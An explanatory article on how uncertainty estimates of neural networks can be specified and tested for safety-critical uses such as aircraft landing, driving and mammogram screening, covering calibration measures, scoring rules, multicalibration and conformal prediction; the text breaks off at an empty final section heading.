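# Requirements for uncertainty estimates of neural networks in safety-critical systems

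## What is an uncertainty estimate, and what does a safety-critical system do with it?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable weights. Training sets these weights so that the function's outputs fit a collection of examples. In aircraft, vehicles and hospitals, lives can depend on outputs such as where the runway lies in a camera image, whether the object ahead is a person, or how likely a mammogram is to show cancer. Some outputs are wrong, and the output alone doesn't show which ones. An uncertainty estimate, produced by the network or by a component that engineers add to it, is meant to indicate the likely error of a single output. Fraunhofer's *Uncertainties we can rely on* gives the example of a car that has a fraction of a second to decide whether the object on the road is a person. Other parts of the car's safety system use the uncertainty value to calculate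 how safe the current situation is.

### The forms an estimate takes

Four forms are common.

- A class probability. A network that sorts objects on the road might report pedestrian 0.90, cyclist 0.07, signpost 0.03.
- A predicted mean and standard deviation. A network that locates a runway corner might report a horizontal position of 412 pixels with a standard deviation of 1.5 pixels.
- An interval or a set, such as "38 to 46 metres" or "pedestrian or cyclist", together with the share of cases in which the truth should lie inside. In earlier robotics work that *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) describes, the radius of such a region is the clearance that a robot keeps from people.
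- A bare score. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, shows mammograms with uncertainty scores of 0.57, 0.86 and 0.98. The first counted as certain and the other two as uncertain. Nothing in the number 0.57 tells a reader how often the AI errs at that score.

A standard deviation can be converted into an interval by assuming a distribution for the errors. Either can be used as a score, but converting a score into a standard deviation or an interval requires further data.

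### How networks produce estimates

Most classifiers end in a softmax, which takes one raw number per class, exponentiates each and divides by the sum. Raw values of 4.0, 1.4 and 0.6 give the 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03 above. The division makes the results add up to 1, whether or not they match how often the network is right. Fraunhofer gives the example of a network trained only on dogs and domestic cats, which may well label a jaguar "domestic cat" with very high confidence. Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues (2021) note in *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* that deeper networks tend to put too much probability on the top class. This concern may be somewhat dated, since Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) write in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* that modern networks often do better in this respect than the older ones on which much of the literature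 is based.

A network can also predict its own standard deviation. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that outputs a position and a standard deviation for each runway corner. The training images aren't labeled with correct standard deviations, so the network learns them through the training loss, the quantity that training minimizes. For an error *e* and a predicted standard deviation σ, the usual Gaussian loss is *e*²/(2σ²) + ln σ. The first term is large when σ is small relative to the error, and the second grows with σ. Over a group of cases that look alike to the network, the average loss is lowest when σ² equals the mean squared error.

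To build an ensemble, engineers train several networks, commonly five, from different random starting points, then average their outputs and use the spread as the uncertainty estimate. Gillis and Trappenberg call this the de facto gold standard, though five networks take five times the computation of one. Monte Carlo dropout takes less computation because it requires training only one network. Dropout switches off a random part of the network during training. If it stays on in use, repeated runs on the same input give different answers, and their spread is the estimate. Since all the runs are variants of one trained network, they resemble each other, and the method tends to understate uncertainty far from the training data.

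The last option leaves the network unchanged and fits a separate component afterwards. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (Klushyn, Rivero Sesma et al., 2026), a paper led from Airbus, describes an add-on trained to predict how a frozen network's errors scatter in two dimensions for each point the network locates. One reason the paper gives for freezing the network is that changing the predictions of a validated network may require a new evaluation or certification. Temperature scaling and conformal prediction are simpler add-ons. Temperature scaling divides all the raw class values by one number, which engineers fit on held-out data. Conformal prediction turns almost any score into intervals or sets with a stated coverage.

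### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

The literature sorts uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness or noise in the case itself. For example, a blurred image may not contain enough information to place the corner. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more training data should reduce it. In an ensemble that predicts standard deviations, the standard way to separate the two is to count the average of the members' variances as aleatoric and the variance of their means as epistemic. If five networks each predict a standard deviation of 2 pixels and place the corner in the same location, this suggests a noisy image. If their locations lie 10 pixels apart, the image is probably unfamiliar.

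The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on what information is available, which makes it hard to write separate requirements for each. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that someone who knew a coin's full physical state could predict even a coin toss better than chance. Similarly, *JUCAL* (2026) notes that measuring an additional feature can remove some of the "irreducible" uncertainty in data. Gillis and Trappenberg conclude that the split is a modelling convention, not a property of the data.

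The definitions also conflict. *Position* (2025) contrasts researchers who define epistemic uncertainty as disagreement between models with others who define it as the number of models that remain plausible. If only two models remain plausible and they give opposite answers, epistemic uncertainty is at its highest by the first definition and near its lowest by the second. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that the two categories are incomplete, because some uncertainty is neither noise nor reducible with more training data. In its example, the answer depends entirely on one hidden fact, which is as uncertain as a coin toss. No amount of data from ordinary use reveals that fact, but a single observation of a different kind does. *Position* (2026) cites several experiments in which aleatoric measures identified unfamiliar inputs better than epistemic ones, the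 opposite of what the theory suggests.

*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) seems to offer the most usable way to distinguish epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. It calls uncertainty reducible only relative to a stated resource, such as more data or a better sensor. The distinction then remains useful for diagnosis, because engineers can use it to decide which resource to acquire. A tester cannot check a requirement that a network "report its epistemic uncertainty" if the requirement names no resource. Klushyn and colleagues instead model the errors that the frozen network actually makes, whatever the cause, without separating the two kinds of uncertainty.

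### Four uses

The simplest response to an uncertain output is to reject it. *Vision transformer-based uncertainty quantification for triaging skin lesions* reports a simulation with images of skin lesions in which a network classified 92.4% of cases correctly. Rejecting the most uncertain 10% raised accuracy on the rest to 95.1%, and rejecting 20% raised it to 98.2%. Per 100 cases, the 20 rejected ones contained about 6 of the network's 7 or 8 errors and about 14 correct answers.

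Rejecting outputs this way only requires wrong outputs to have higher uncertainty than correct ones, so the size of the estimates doesn't matter. When Klushyn and colleagues rescaled their estimates to match the observed errors, the measure of how well uncertainty ranked the points barely changed. A deployed system also needs a fixed rejection threshold because cases arrive one at a time, and that threshold is meaningful only while new cases resemble earlier ones. Valentin and colleagues warn that a network may be badly wrong on unfamiliar images and still output a small standard deviation, so their landing system also checks whether the predicted corners fit the known shape of the runway.

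A system that weights a network's output against other sensors needs uncertainty estimates that have the right size as well as the right order. The landing system of Klushyn and colleagues passes its camera-based position to a Kalman filter, the standard algorithm for merging sensor readings, which gives a reading more weight the smaller its stated variance. They call the estimate "a functional requirement rather than a diagnostic add-on", because the filter cannot run without it. If the camera and a second, independent sensor each have errors with a standard deviation of 10 metres, the best average weights them equally and has an error of 7.1 metres. If the camera's stated uncertainty is 5 metres, the camera gets 80% of the weight and the true error of the average rises to 8.2 metres, but the filter computes an error of 4.5 metres. If the stated uncertainty is 20 metres, the true error is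 also 8.2 metres, but the filter computes 8.9. Both mistakes make the average less accurate, but only overconfidence makes the filter underestimate its error.

A planner can also use an uncertainty estimate to widen its safety margin. In *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors*, Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell (2026) simulated a robot that crosses a crowd and avoids the regions where a network predicts pedestrians will be. They retrained several of these networks so that the regions contained closer to the correct share of pedestrians' actual positions. With one network in one busy scene, collisions fell from 29% to 15% of 52 runs, while the path grew by less than half a metre. Results elsewhere were mixed. With another network in another scene, collisions rose from 9% to 16% of 44 runs, but that is a difference of about three collisions, and retraining had barely improved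 that network's calibration.

Whether a margin is safe depends on how often the pedestrian ends up beyond the outer edge of the region. An estimate can have the right variance and still get this frequency wrong. On a public set of photographs of people, Klushyn and colleagues corrected the scale of their Gaussian distributions and found that the regions still did not contain the stated share of points, because large errors were more common than in a Gaussian distribution. The Gaussian fitted much better on their runway images. Regions that are too wide are also a problem, because they make the robot take detours or stop altogether.

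The fourth use is handing the decision over to a person. The Dutch study behind the RSNA release simulated this with 41,469 past screening mammograms, using half to set the thresholds and half to test the scheme. The AI decided the 38% of cases where it counted as certain, and pairs of radiologists read the rest. With this scheme, 6.6 cancers were detected per 1,000 mammograms, compared with 6.7 for radiologists alone, and 23.6 per 1,000 led to recalls for further tests, compared with 23.9. Among the cases the AI decided, it would have missed one cancer found at screening, in the mammogram with the score of 0.57.

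Referring a case to a person helps only if the person is more likely than the system to get it right. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) tested an AI that, on its own, found fewer cancers than the average radiologist (84.6% against 87.2% on data from new sites) and raised more false alarms. When the AI decided only the cases it was confident about and referred the rest, the combination found 2.6 percentage points more cancers than the radiologist alone, with fewer false alarms. An uncertainty score that picked out cases hard for everyone would not have achieved this. Both studies use radiologists' past decisions as a stand-in for what they would decide when working with such a system.

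### What a requirement would have to look like

A requirement states what a system must do or be, in a form that can be checked. The acceptance criterion, which sits above the individual requirements, is the highest level of risk at which the responsible people judge the system safe enough. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) has a clause on specifying such criteria. The standard covers hazards that arise although nothing has broken, for instance because a sensor's algorithm performs too poorly, and neural networks usually fail this way. An acceptance criterion can be stated in plain words. According to UN News (2026), a new UN regulation on automated driving requires performance that matches or exceeds a competent human driver's. Getting from such a criterion to a number for one network's standard deviation takes many further steps.

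Any such number also needs a stated scope, called the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions in which the system is supposed to work. For a landing camera, these might be certain runways, distances, approach angles and weather. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) notes that developers of road vehicles build this domain from scenarios, and proposes that aviation define it by the parameters of the data. The European aviation regulator EASA makes the domain central to its planned approval of machine learning, but *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that developers get no further guidance on how to define one.

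An ordinary software requirement specifies the output for a given input. A function that converts feet to metres must return 304.8 for 1,000, and one test shows whether it does. Some requirements on an uncertainty estimate can be checked the same way, for example that it arrive within a set number of milliseconds or that a standard deviation be positive. The main requirement is that the estimate be correct, which a single outcome generally cannot show. If a network reports "pedestrian, 0.90" and the object is a pedestrian, the outcome is also consistent with 0.60 or 0.99. Had the object been a signpost, 0.90 could still have been a sound estimate. Likewise, a 95% interval that misses the true value may be one of the 5% expected to miss.

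The true probability for an image could be defined as the share of pedestrians among all scenes that would produce exactly that image. Nobody can observe this share, because the same image practically never comes twice, and the share would also change if the car had one more sensor. Testers can instead check a series of predictions. Among a thousand objects with a reported pedestrian probability of 0.90, about nine hundred should be pedestrians. Valentin and colleagues accordingly define calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, for a series of predictions. *Approaching Neural Network Uncertainty Realism* (2021) similarly requires estimates in safety-critical systems to resemble the errors the network actually makes. A requirement of this type has to specify the population of cases, the quantity to compute over them and the tolerated deviation. Even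 then, a bad estimator can pass or a good one can fail because of chance variation in the sample.

Anyone who has to approve such a system therefore needs to know which properties the estimate must have given how the system uses it, how to specify those properties so that a test can show whether they hold, and who decides whether the test result is good enough.

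## What makes an estimate statistically right?

### Calibration

Calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, has several exact definitions. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the one that is still most common. It concerns the class that a classifier ranks highest, whose probability is called the confidence. For every value *p* between 0 and 1, a share *p* of the outputs with confidence *p* must be correct.

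Checking only the highest probability leaves out the other classes, which can matter for safety. Suppose a network assigns the probabilities signpost 0.90, pedestrian 0.05 and cyclist 0.05 to each of 1,000 objects, of which 900 are signposts and 100 are pedestrians. The 0.90 is correct, but pedestrians are twice as common as predicted. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) describes two stricter definitions. Class-wise calibration requires that 5% of all objects given a pedestrian probability of 0.05 are pedestrians, and likewise for every other class and value. Multiclass calibration requires the frequencies of all classes to match the predicted probabilities among objects given the same full list of probabilities. A planner that brakes for a small chance of a pedestrian needs at least class-wise calibration. Multiclass calibration is rarely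 testable because, with many classes, few objects receive similar lists.

For a predicted number, such as a distance, the definition uses quantiles. The 90% quantile of a predicted distribution is the value below which the true value should lie with probability 0.9. If a network predicts a distance of 40 metres with a standard deviation of 2 metres and Gaussian errors, its 90% quantile is about 42.6 metres. *Probabilistic Parameter Estimators and Calibration Metrics for Pose Estimation from Image Features* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2024) calls a series of predictions calibrated if the true value lies below the 90% quantile in about 90% of cases, below the median in about half, and so on for every other quantile. Each prediction has its own distribution, so each true value is compared with the quantile of its own prediction.

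### Sharpness and ranking

Perfectly calibrated predictions can still be useless to a pilot. For example, a network could ignore the camera image and always report the average runway position, with a standard deviation that matches how much the positions usually vary. Sharpness measures how narrow or decisive the predicted distributions, intervals or sets are. It depends only on the predictions, so a network can become sharper by understating its errors. Sharpness is therefore a merit only in calibrated estimates.

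Only the ranking by uncertainty matters for rejecting outputs. The usual measure of ranking is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong output has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking gives 1 and a random ranking gives 0.5 on average. Halving every stated uncertainty leaves the AUROC unchanged, so the AUROC does not measure overconfidence.

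The table shows four ways of stating confidence on the same 100 outputs, 90 of them correct. The calibration error is the average gap between each stated confidence and the observed share of correct outputs among those given that confidence. The last column gives the Brier score, explained below, where lower is better.

| Stated confidence | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
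| 0.90 on every output | 0 | 0.50 | 0.090 |
| 1.00 on every output | 0.100 | 0.50 | 0.100 |
| 0.99 on the 90 correct outputs, 0.98 on the 10 wrong ones | 0.107 | 1.00 | 0.096 |
| 1.00 on 80 correct outputs, 0.50 on the other 20, of which 10 are correct | 0 | 0.94 | 0.050 |

Suppose a network's outputs are correct 90% of the time. A constant confidence of 0.90 is calibrated but doesn't help decide which outputs to reject. A constant 1.00 is as sharp as possible but overconfident. If the network assigns 0.99 to every correct output and 0.98 to every wrong one, a rejection threshold between the two values removes every error, but a planner that treated 0.98 as the probability of being correct would rely on outputs that are always wrong.

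An estimate's ranking ability also depends on the inputs. *Approaching Neural Network Uncertainty Realism*, by Joachim Sicking and colleagues, reports AUROC values for a network that labels every pixel of a street scene. The ordinary softmax confidence reached 0.945 on normal images and 0.642 on the same images turned upside down. A method that sampled several possible answers raised the AUROC to about 0.72 on the upside-down images, but no sampling method improved on the softmax by more than 0.001 on the normal ones.

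### Expected calibration error

The most common measure of calibration for classifiers is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Confidence values are rarely exactly equal, so testers sort the outputs into bins of similar confidence and compute

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ/N) · |aₖ − cₖ|

where *N* is the number of outputs, nₖ the number in bin *k*, aₖ the share of them that is correct and cₖ their average confidence. Take 1,000 outputs in three bins. The first holds 600 outputs with an average confidence of 0.95, of which 90% are correct. The next holds 300 at 0.80, of which 80% are correct, and the last holds 100 at 0.60, of which only 40% are correct. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.05. The largest gap in any bin, 0.20, is the maximum calibration error.

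Guo and colleagues found an ECE of 4 to 10% for most of the image and text classifiers they tested. A 110-layer network that sorted small photographs into 100 classes had an ECE of 16.5%, and its average confidence was far above its accuracy. An older five-layer design had an ECE of 4.9%. They attribute the overconfidence to training, because raising a network's confidence can still lower the training loss once the network classifies nearly all its training images correctly. Temperature scaling cut the 110-layer network's ECE to 1.3%.

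The common claim that modern networks are overconfident comes from that work, but it describes the networks of 2017. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compared 180 image classifiers and found that several of the newest families were both more accurate and better calibrated than earlier ones. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found underconfidence in still newer networks. One of these, ConvNeXt, classified 86.2% of a standard set of photographs correctly but had an ECE of 0.094 because its confidence was too low. An older network with 81.8% accuracy had an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced the two values to 0.016 and 0.021, respectively.

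On four sets of medical images, however, Hekler and colleagues found that the age of a network's design didn't matter. The two convolutional networks, one old and one new, were the best calibrated on all four sets. Developers can't tell from a network's generation whether it will be overconfident on runways or mammograms, so they have to measure its calibration on those images.

### Why a low calibration error is a weak pass mark

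It would be simple to require an ECE below, say, 0.02. There are several problems with that.

The expected calibration error (ECE) depends on the choice of bins. Suppose 500 outputs have confidence 0.92 and 98% of them are correct, while another 500 have confidence 0.98 and 92% are correct. A single bin from 0.9 to 1.0 has an average confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 95%, so the ECE is zero. Splitting the bin at 0.95 raises the ECE to 0.06.

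Chance also raises the ECE in small samples, because random gaps in either direction count as positive. Consider a perfectly calibrated network with ten bins of 100 outputs each, all with confidence near 0.90. The share of correct outputs in a bin varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.03, which gives an average ECE of about 0.024, so the network would usually exceed the limit of 0.02. With 10,000 outputs per bin, the average would be 0.0024. Two suppliers with test sets of different sizes therefore cannot compare their ECE values directly.

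A third problem is that the ECE measures absolute differences, while safety cases often depend on ratios. Lane points out that tenfold errors barely affect the ECE when the probabilities are small. If a network estimates its error probability at 0.1% but errs in 1% of cases, its ECE is 0.009, lower than that of either network above after temperature scaling. The ECE also doesn't show whether a network is overconfident or underconfident. ConvNeXt's ECE of 0.094 came from underconfidence, which causes unnecessary rejections, but an overconfident network could have the same value.

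The maximum calibration error is the largest gap in any bin, not an average across bins, and Lane suggests that it may suit safety-critical uses best. But because it depends on a single bin, often one with few outputs, *h-calibration* (2025) leaves it out of a comparison of methods.

Averaging within a bin is harder to avoid. Suppose a detector assigns 99% confidence to each of 10,000 frames and is wrong on 45 of the 9,000 day frames and 55 of the 1,000 night frames. Its overall error rate is 1%, which matches its confidence, so the ECE is zero. But the error rate is 0.5% by day and 5.5% at night, and the night rate is 5.5 times what the confidence implies. Different bins would not reveal this, since all frames have the same confidence, and the maximum calibration error is also zero. A car driven only at night would have the 5.5% error rate on every trip.

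### Calibration within groups and multicalibration

The direct remedy is to require calibration separately for day and night frames. The detector's estimates would then have to be 99.5% by day and 94.5% at night. The conditions that define the operational design domain are natural candidates for such groups. However, the system can adjust its estimates to a group only if it can recognise that group in use.

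Checking one condition at a time can still miss a combination of conditions for which the estimate is wrong. Suppose a detector outputs an error probability of 1% for every frame, and testers collect 1,000 frames each from dry days, wet days, dry nights and wet nights. They find 19 errors on dry days, 1 on wet days, 1 on dry nights and 19 on wet nights. The day, night, dry and wet groups each contain 20 errors in 2,000 frames, which matches the estimate of 1%, but the error rate on wet nights is 1.9%.

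Multicalibration requires calibration within many overlapping groups at once. Developers choose the groups and a tolerance. Within each group, and for each stated probability, the observed frequency must match the stated probability to within the tolerance. Combinations of group and stated probability with very few cases are usually exempted or given a low weight, because chance alone would produce large gaps there.

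A simple procedure achieves this on a given set of data. It searches for a group and a stated probability where the gap exceeds the tolerance, shifts the estimates there by the gap, and repeats. Each shift lowers the mean squared difference between estimates and outcomes by the share of cases shifted times the squared gap. This mean cannot fall below zero, so the procedure must end. In the day and night example, two shifts are enough.

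The result covers only the listed groups. In the example with rain, a list of "day", "night", "dry" and "wet" would leave the detector unchanged, while adding "wet night" would expose the error. Longer lists need more data, since each combination of group and stated probability requires enough cases to estimate a frequency. With one group per input, there would be no frequencies to check. Lane describes a diagram that helps find groups nobody thought to list by splitting the inputs in each confidence bin into two sets whose accuracies differ as much as possible. Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration*, note the same weakness in measures for numerical predictions, where good averages can hide subgroups whose errors are much larger or smaller than stated.

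### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule gives each prediction a number based on the stated probability and the outcome. Under the usual convention, lower scores are better. The rule is proper if stating the true probability gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if every other probability gives a worse one.

The Brier score for a yes-or-no outcome is (*c* − *y*)², where *c* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true probability is *p*, the expected score is

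*p*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *p*)*c*² = (*c* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The last term does not depend on the stated probability *c*, and the term before it reaches its minimum of zero when *c* = *p*. If the true probability is 0.9, stating 0.90 gives an expected score of 0.090 and stating 0.99 gives 0.098. The absolute difference |*c* − *y*|, by contrast, rewards exaggeration, because its expected value is 0.18 when stating 0.90 but 0.10 when stating 1.00.

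Over many predictions, the average Brier score splits into three parts:

Brier score = calibration − resolution + uncertainty of the outcomes.

The calibration part, which Lane calls reliability, is the average squared difference between each stated probability and the frequency observed for it. Resolution is the average squared difference between those frequencies and the overall frequency, so it is high when the network separates likely cases from unlikely ones. The last part depends only on the outcomes and is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 in every row of the table above. The constant estimate of 0.90 has a calibration part and a resolution of zero, so it scores 0.090. The mixture of 1.00 and 0.50 also has a calibration part of zero, but its resolution of 0.04 lowers the score to 0.050. If every stated probability is different, as with most networks, each frequency comes from a single case and the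 split is uninformative, so testers need bins here too.

Another strictly proper rule is the logarithmic score, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to what happened. For a predicted number, it uses the probability density instead, and for a Gaussian it equals the training loss described in the previous section, apart from a constant. Minderer and colleagues note that a network that minimised such a loss perfectly with unlimited data would be calibrated. But with finite data, the network can overfit. The logarithmic score is also infinite if the network gave probability zero to what happened, so one wrongly labelled test image can dominate the result.

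A good score alone does not show that a network meets a safety limit, because accuracy can make up for bad calibration. A network that is correct in 98% of cases and always outputs a confidence of 1.00 is overconfident, but its Brier score is 0.02. This is better than the 0.09 of a calibrated network that is correct in 90% of cases and always outputs 0.90. For the same reason, *h-calibration* does not count the Brier and logarithmic scores as direct measures of calibration.

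Scores also change little when estimates are wrong only in rare conditions. Correcting the day and night detector lowers its Brier score only from 0.0099 to 0.0097. Scores are similarly insensitive to errors in the tails of a distribution. If errors are Gaussian and every stated standard deviation is 10% too small, the logarithmic score worsens by only about 0.012 on average, but errors larger than five stated standard deviations become about twelve times as frequent as the predictions imply. A limit on rare, large errors therefore requires a separate test of those errors.

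### Uncertainty realism

Sicking and colleagues propose a test that compares the whole distribution of errors with the stated one. For a single predicted number, the test divides the squared error by the stated variance. For several numbers predicted together, it uses the squared Mahalanobis distance,

*M*² = (*y* − *μ*)ᵀ *C*⁻¹ (*y* − *μ*)

where *y* is the true position, *μ* the predicted one and *C* the stated covariance matrix, which describes the size and direction of the expected scatter. If the estimates are right and the errors Gaussian, *M*² follows a known distribution, the chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are predicted numbers. This holds even though each case has its own *μ* and *C*, so the test can pool all cases. With four numbers, *M*² should average 4 and exceed 13.3 in 1% of cases.

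The researchers applied the test to SqueezeDet, a small object detector, on KITTI, a public set of street scenes. The detector outputs the centre coordinates, width and height of a box around each object. They ran it repeatedly with Monte Carlo dropout and took the mean and covariance of the resulting boxes.

The estimates clearly failed. The scatter of the repeated runs was about a tenth as wide as the actual errors. After the researchers rescaled it to match, very large errors were still more common than the Gaussian predicted. The direction in which the runs varied most was no closer to the direction of the actual error than a random direction. For a Gaussian, 99% of errors lie within 2.576 standard deviations, but the actual 99% limit was larger, in places much larger. The researchers recommend stating such quantiles directly, or the average of the worst errors, instead of a multiple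 of the standard deviation.

The same estimates were useful for ranking, since boxes with larger stated uncertainty tended to have larger errors. A developer who tested only the ranking would have approved the estimates for rejecting outputs, perhaps rightly, but wouldn't have learned whether they were suitable for a filter or a safety margin. The result is for one small network with dropout in a single layer, which Sicking and colleagues describe as a common setup, and it doesn't show that dropout gives poor estimates in general.

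Passing the test would not be enough either, because an inaccurate network passes if its stated uncertainties are suitably large. The result also depends on the amount of data. The test yields a p-value, the probability of a mismatch at least as large as the one observed if the estimates were right. Lane observes that with enough data such tests reject every real model, since no real data fit a theoretical distribution perfectly. A supplier could therefore improve the chance of passing by testing on less data. Setting a tolerance, for instance on how often errors may exceed the 99% limit, would avoid this.

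### Do the measures agree?

Lane counts 82 measures for classifiers and object detectors, with about ten new ones a year since 2017. For broad comparisons between networks, the choice of measure may matter little. Minderer et al. and Hekler et al. both repeated their main analyses with the Brier score, the logarithmic score and other versions of the ECE, and their findings held.

For predicted numbers, the measures disagree severely. Wibbeke and colleagues trained ensembles of five networks on 16 real and 10 synthetic data sets, then ranked the data sets by each of 13 measures. On the real data, the proper scores largely agreed with one another, as did most of the measures that use bins or count how often the true value lies within stated limits. But the two groups ranked the data sets in partly opposite orders, and one data set ranked well by the proper scores and worst by the others. Some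 of this disagreement is unsurprising, because the proper scores also reward accuracy, and several of them are in the units of the predicted quantity.

The researchers also compared results before and after recalibrating the estimates with four established methods. For nearly every combination of data set and method, at least one measure improved while another got worse. This is more troubling because each comparison stays within one data set.

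To find out which measures to trust, they simulated predictions with known, correct uncertainties and then distorted them in four ways. When they multiplied all standard deviations by 0.9, most of the binned measures worsened noticeably, while the proper scores generally changed by less than 3%, the threshold for detection. This fits the small change in the logarithmic score calculated above. When they multiplied the predicted values by 0.9, most proper scores improved on some data sets. This improvement may be partly justified, because shrinking noisy predictions also shrinks their noise and can reduce the average error where the true values are small.

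Two measures did best overall. The expected normalized calibration error (ENCE) sorts predictions into bins by their stated standard deviation. For each bin, it divides the gap between the stated error and the actual root mean squared error by the stated error. If a landing system's stated error is 2 pixels and the actual figure is 3, that bin contributes 0.5. Because the gap is divided by the stated error, an actual error three times the stated one counts the same whether the stated value is small or large. The other measure, the coverage width-based criterion, takes the average width of the intervals and adds a steep penalty if too few contain the truth. The user chooses a constant that sets its sensitivity. At the usual setting, and with Gaussian errors, standard deviations 10% too small would reduce the coverage of a 95% interval to about 92% and raise the criterion roughly 4.5-fold.

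Wibbeke and colleagues recommend the ENCE, with at least 500 to 1,000 test cases and about 100 per bin. They cite an earlier, smaller comparison of four measures on four synthetic data sets, which favoured a different measure that checks the quantiles over the whole series. Even the ENCE would miss a night-time problem like the one described above, because it averages over all cases with a similar stated uncertainty. Since the measures disagree, a requirement that does not specify one lets a supplier choose a favourable measure after seeing the results.

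## Which guarantees hold whatever the network does?

The measures in the previous section show how well an estimator did on one test set. With conformal prediction, engineers instead choose the coverage in advance, and the method makes the intervals as wide as needed to reach it, even if the network is poor. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes the method as making no assumptions about the model and minimal ones about the data.

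### Split conformal prediction

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes split conformal prediction, the most widely used version of conformal prediction, in four steps.

1. Choose a score that measures how badly a candidate answer fits the network's output. For a distance, this can be the absolute error, or the absolute error divided by the predicted standard deviation. For a class, it can be 1 minus the probability that the network gives to that class.
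2. Compute the score of the true answer for each of *n* calibration cases, none of which the network saw in training.
3. Choose a miss rate α, and take as the bound the *k*-th smallest score, where *k* is (*n* + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.
4. For each new case, output all answers whose score is at most the bound.

With 999 calibration cases and a miss rate of 1%, *k* is 1,000 × 0.99, so the bound is the 990th smallest score. If the score is the absolute error and the bound is 6 metres, every interval is the predicted distance plus or minus 6 metres. Dividing the error by the predicted standard deviation lets the width vary. If the bound on this scaled error is 3.1, a prediction with a standard deviation of 2 metres gets an interval of plus or minus 6.2 metres, and one with 0.5 metres gets plus or minus 1.55 metres. Correct Gaussian estimates would give a bound near 2.58, so 3.1 also corrects for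 overconfidence or unusually frequent large errors. For classification, a bound of 0.95 puts every class with a probability of at least 0.05 into the set. If the network assigns an object probabilities of 0.90 for pedestrian, 0.07 for cyclist and 0.03 for signpost, the set contains pedestrian and cyclist.

### Why the guarantee holds

A new interval or set is guaranteed to contain the true value with probability at least 1 − α. This guarantee requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, which means that every ordering of them is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable.

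The proof uses only the ranks of the new case's score and the 999 calibration scores when they are sorted together. Every ordering is equally probable, so if no two scores are equal, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. It lies at or below the bound exactly when its rank is 990 or lower, which has a probability of 990/1,000, or 99%. Ties can only raise the coverage. For other values of *n*, rounding up can also raise it, but by at most 1/(*n* + 1) if there are no ties.

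The network affects only the size of the scores. If its outputs were random noise, the intervals would be very wide but would still contain the true value 99% of the time. A requirement on coverage therefore needs to be paired with one on width.

Exchangeability is easy to violate. If all 999 calibration images come from one landing approach and the new image comes from another, the cases are not exchangeable, because images from one approach resemble each other. Engineers also violate it if they try several networks and keep the one with the smallest calibration scores. A change in weather or runways after calibration violates it too.

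### Three readings of "99% coverage"

A supplier who promises 99% coverage could mean any of these:

- **On average over calibration sets.** If many teams each collected 999 cases and computed their own bound, 99% of all their intervals together would contain the truth.
- **With stated confidence for the set at hand.** This team's bound gives at least 99% coverage, unless its calibration set was unlucky, which happens with at most a stated probability.
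- **For each input.** For this particular image, the interval contains the truth with probability 99%.

The proof by ranks guarantees coverage only on average over calibration sets, but a manufacturer normally calibrates once and then uses the same bound for years. For continuous scores, the coverage from one calibration set follows a known distribution, a result that Angelopoulos and Bates credit to Vladimir Vovk. In the example, the distribution is Beta(990, 10), with a mean of 99% and a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points. About 46% of calibration sets give less than 99% coverage, and about 5% give a miss rate above 1.57%.

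The team can reach the stated confidence by using a stricter bound. If it uses the 995th smallest score instead of the 990th, coverage is at least 99% for about 97% of possible calibration sets. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) gives an exact binomial calculation and a simpler formula, which adds √(−ln δ / (2*n*)) to the nominal miss rate, where *n* is the number of calibration cases and δ is the accepted probability of drawing a calibration set for which the true miss rate exceeds the resulting limit. The simpler formula is of little use for small miss rates. With 999 cases, δ = 5% and a nominal miss rate of 1%, it gives a limit of 4.9%, whereas the exact calculation gives about 1.6%.

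Guaranteeing a small miss rate also requires many calibration cases. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest that about 1,000 are enough for most purposes, but they illustrate this with a miss rate of 10%. For a miss rate of 1 in 10,000, *k* exceeds *n* if there are fewer than 9,999 cases, so the bound is infinite and every interval contains all possible values. With exactly 9,999, the bound is the largest score in the set, so a single mislabelled image can determine the width of every interval. One in twenty calibration sets of this size also gives a true miss rate above 3 in 10,000.

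### Why nobody can promise coverage for each input

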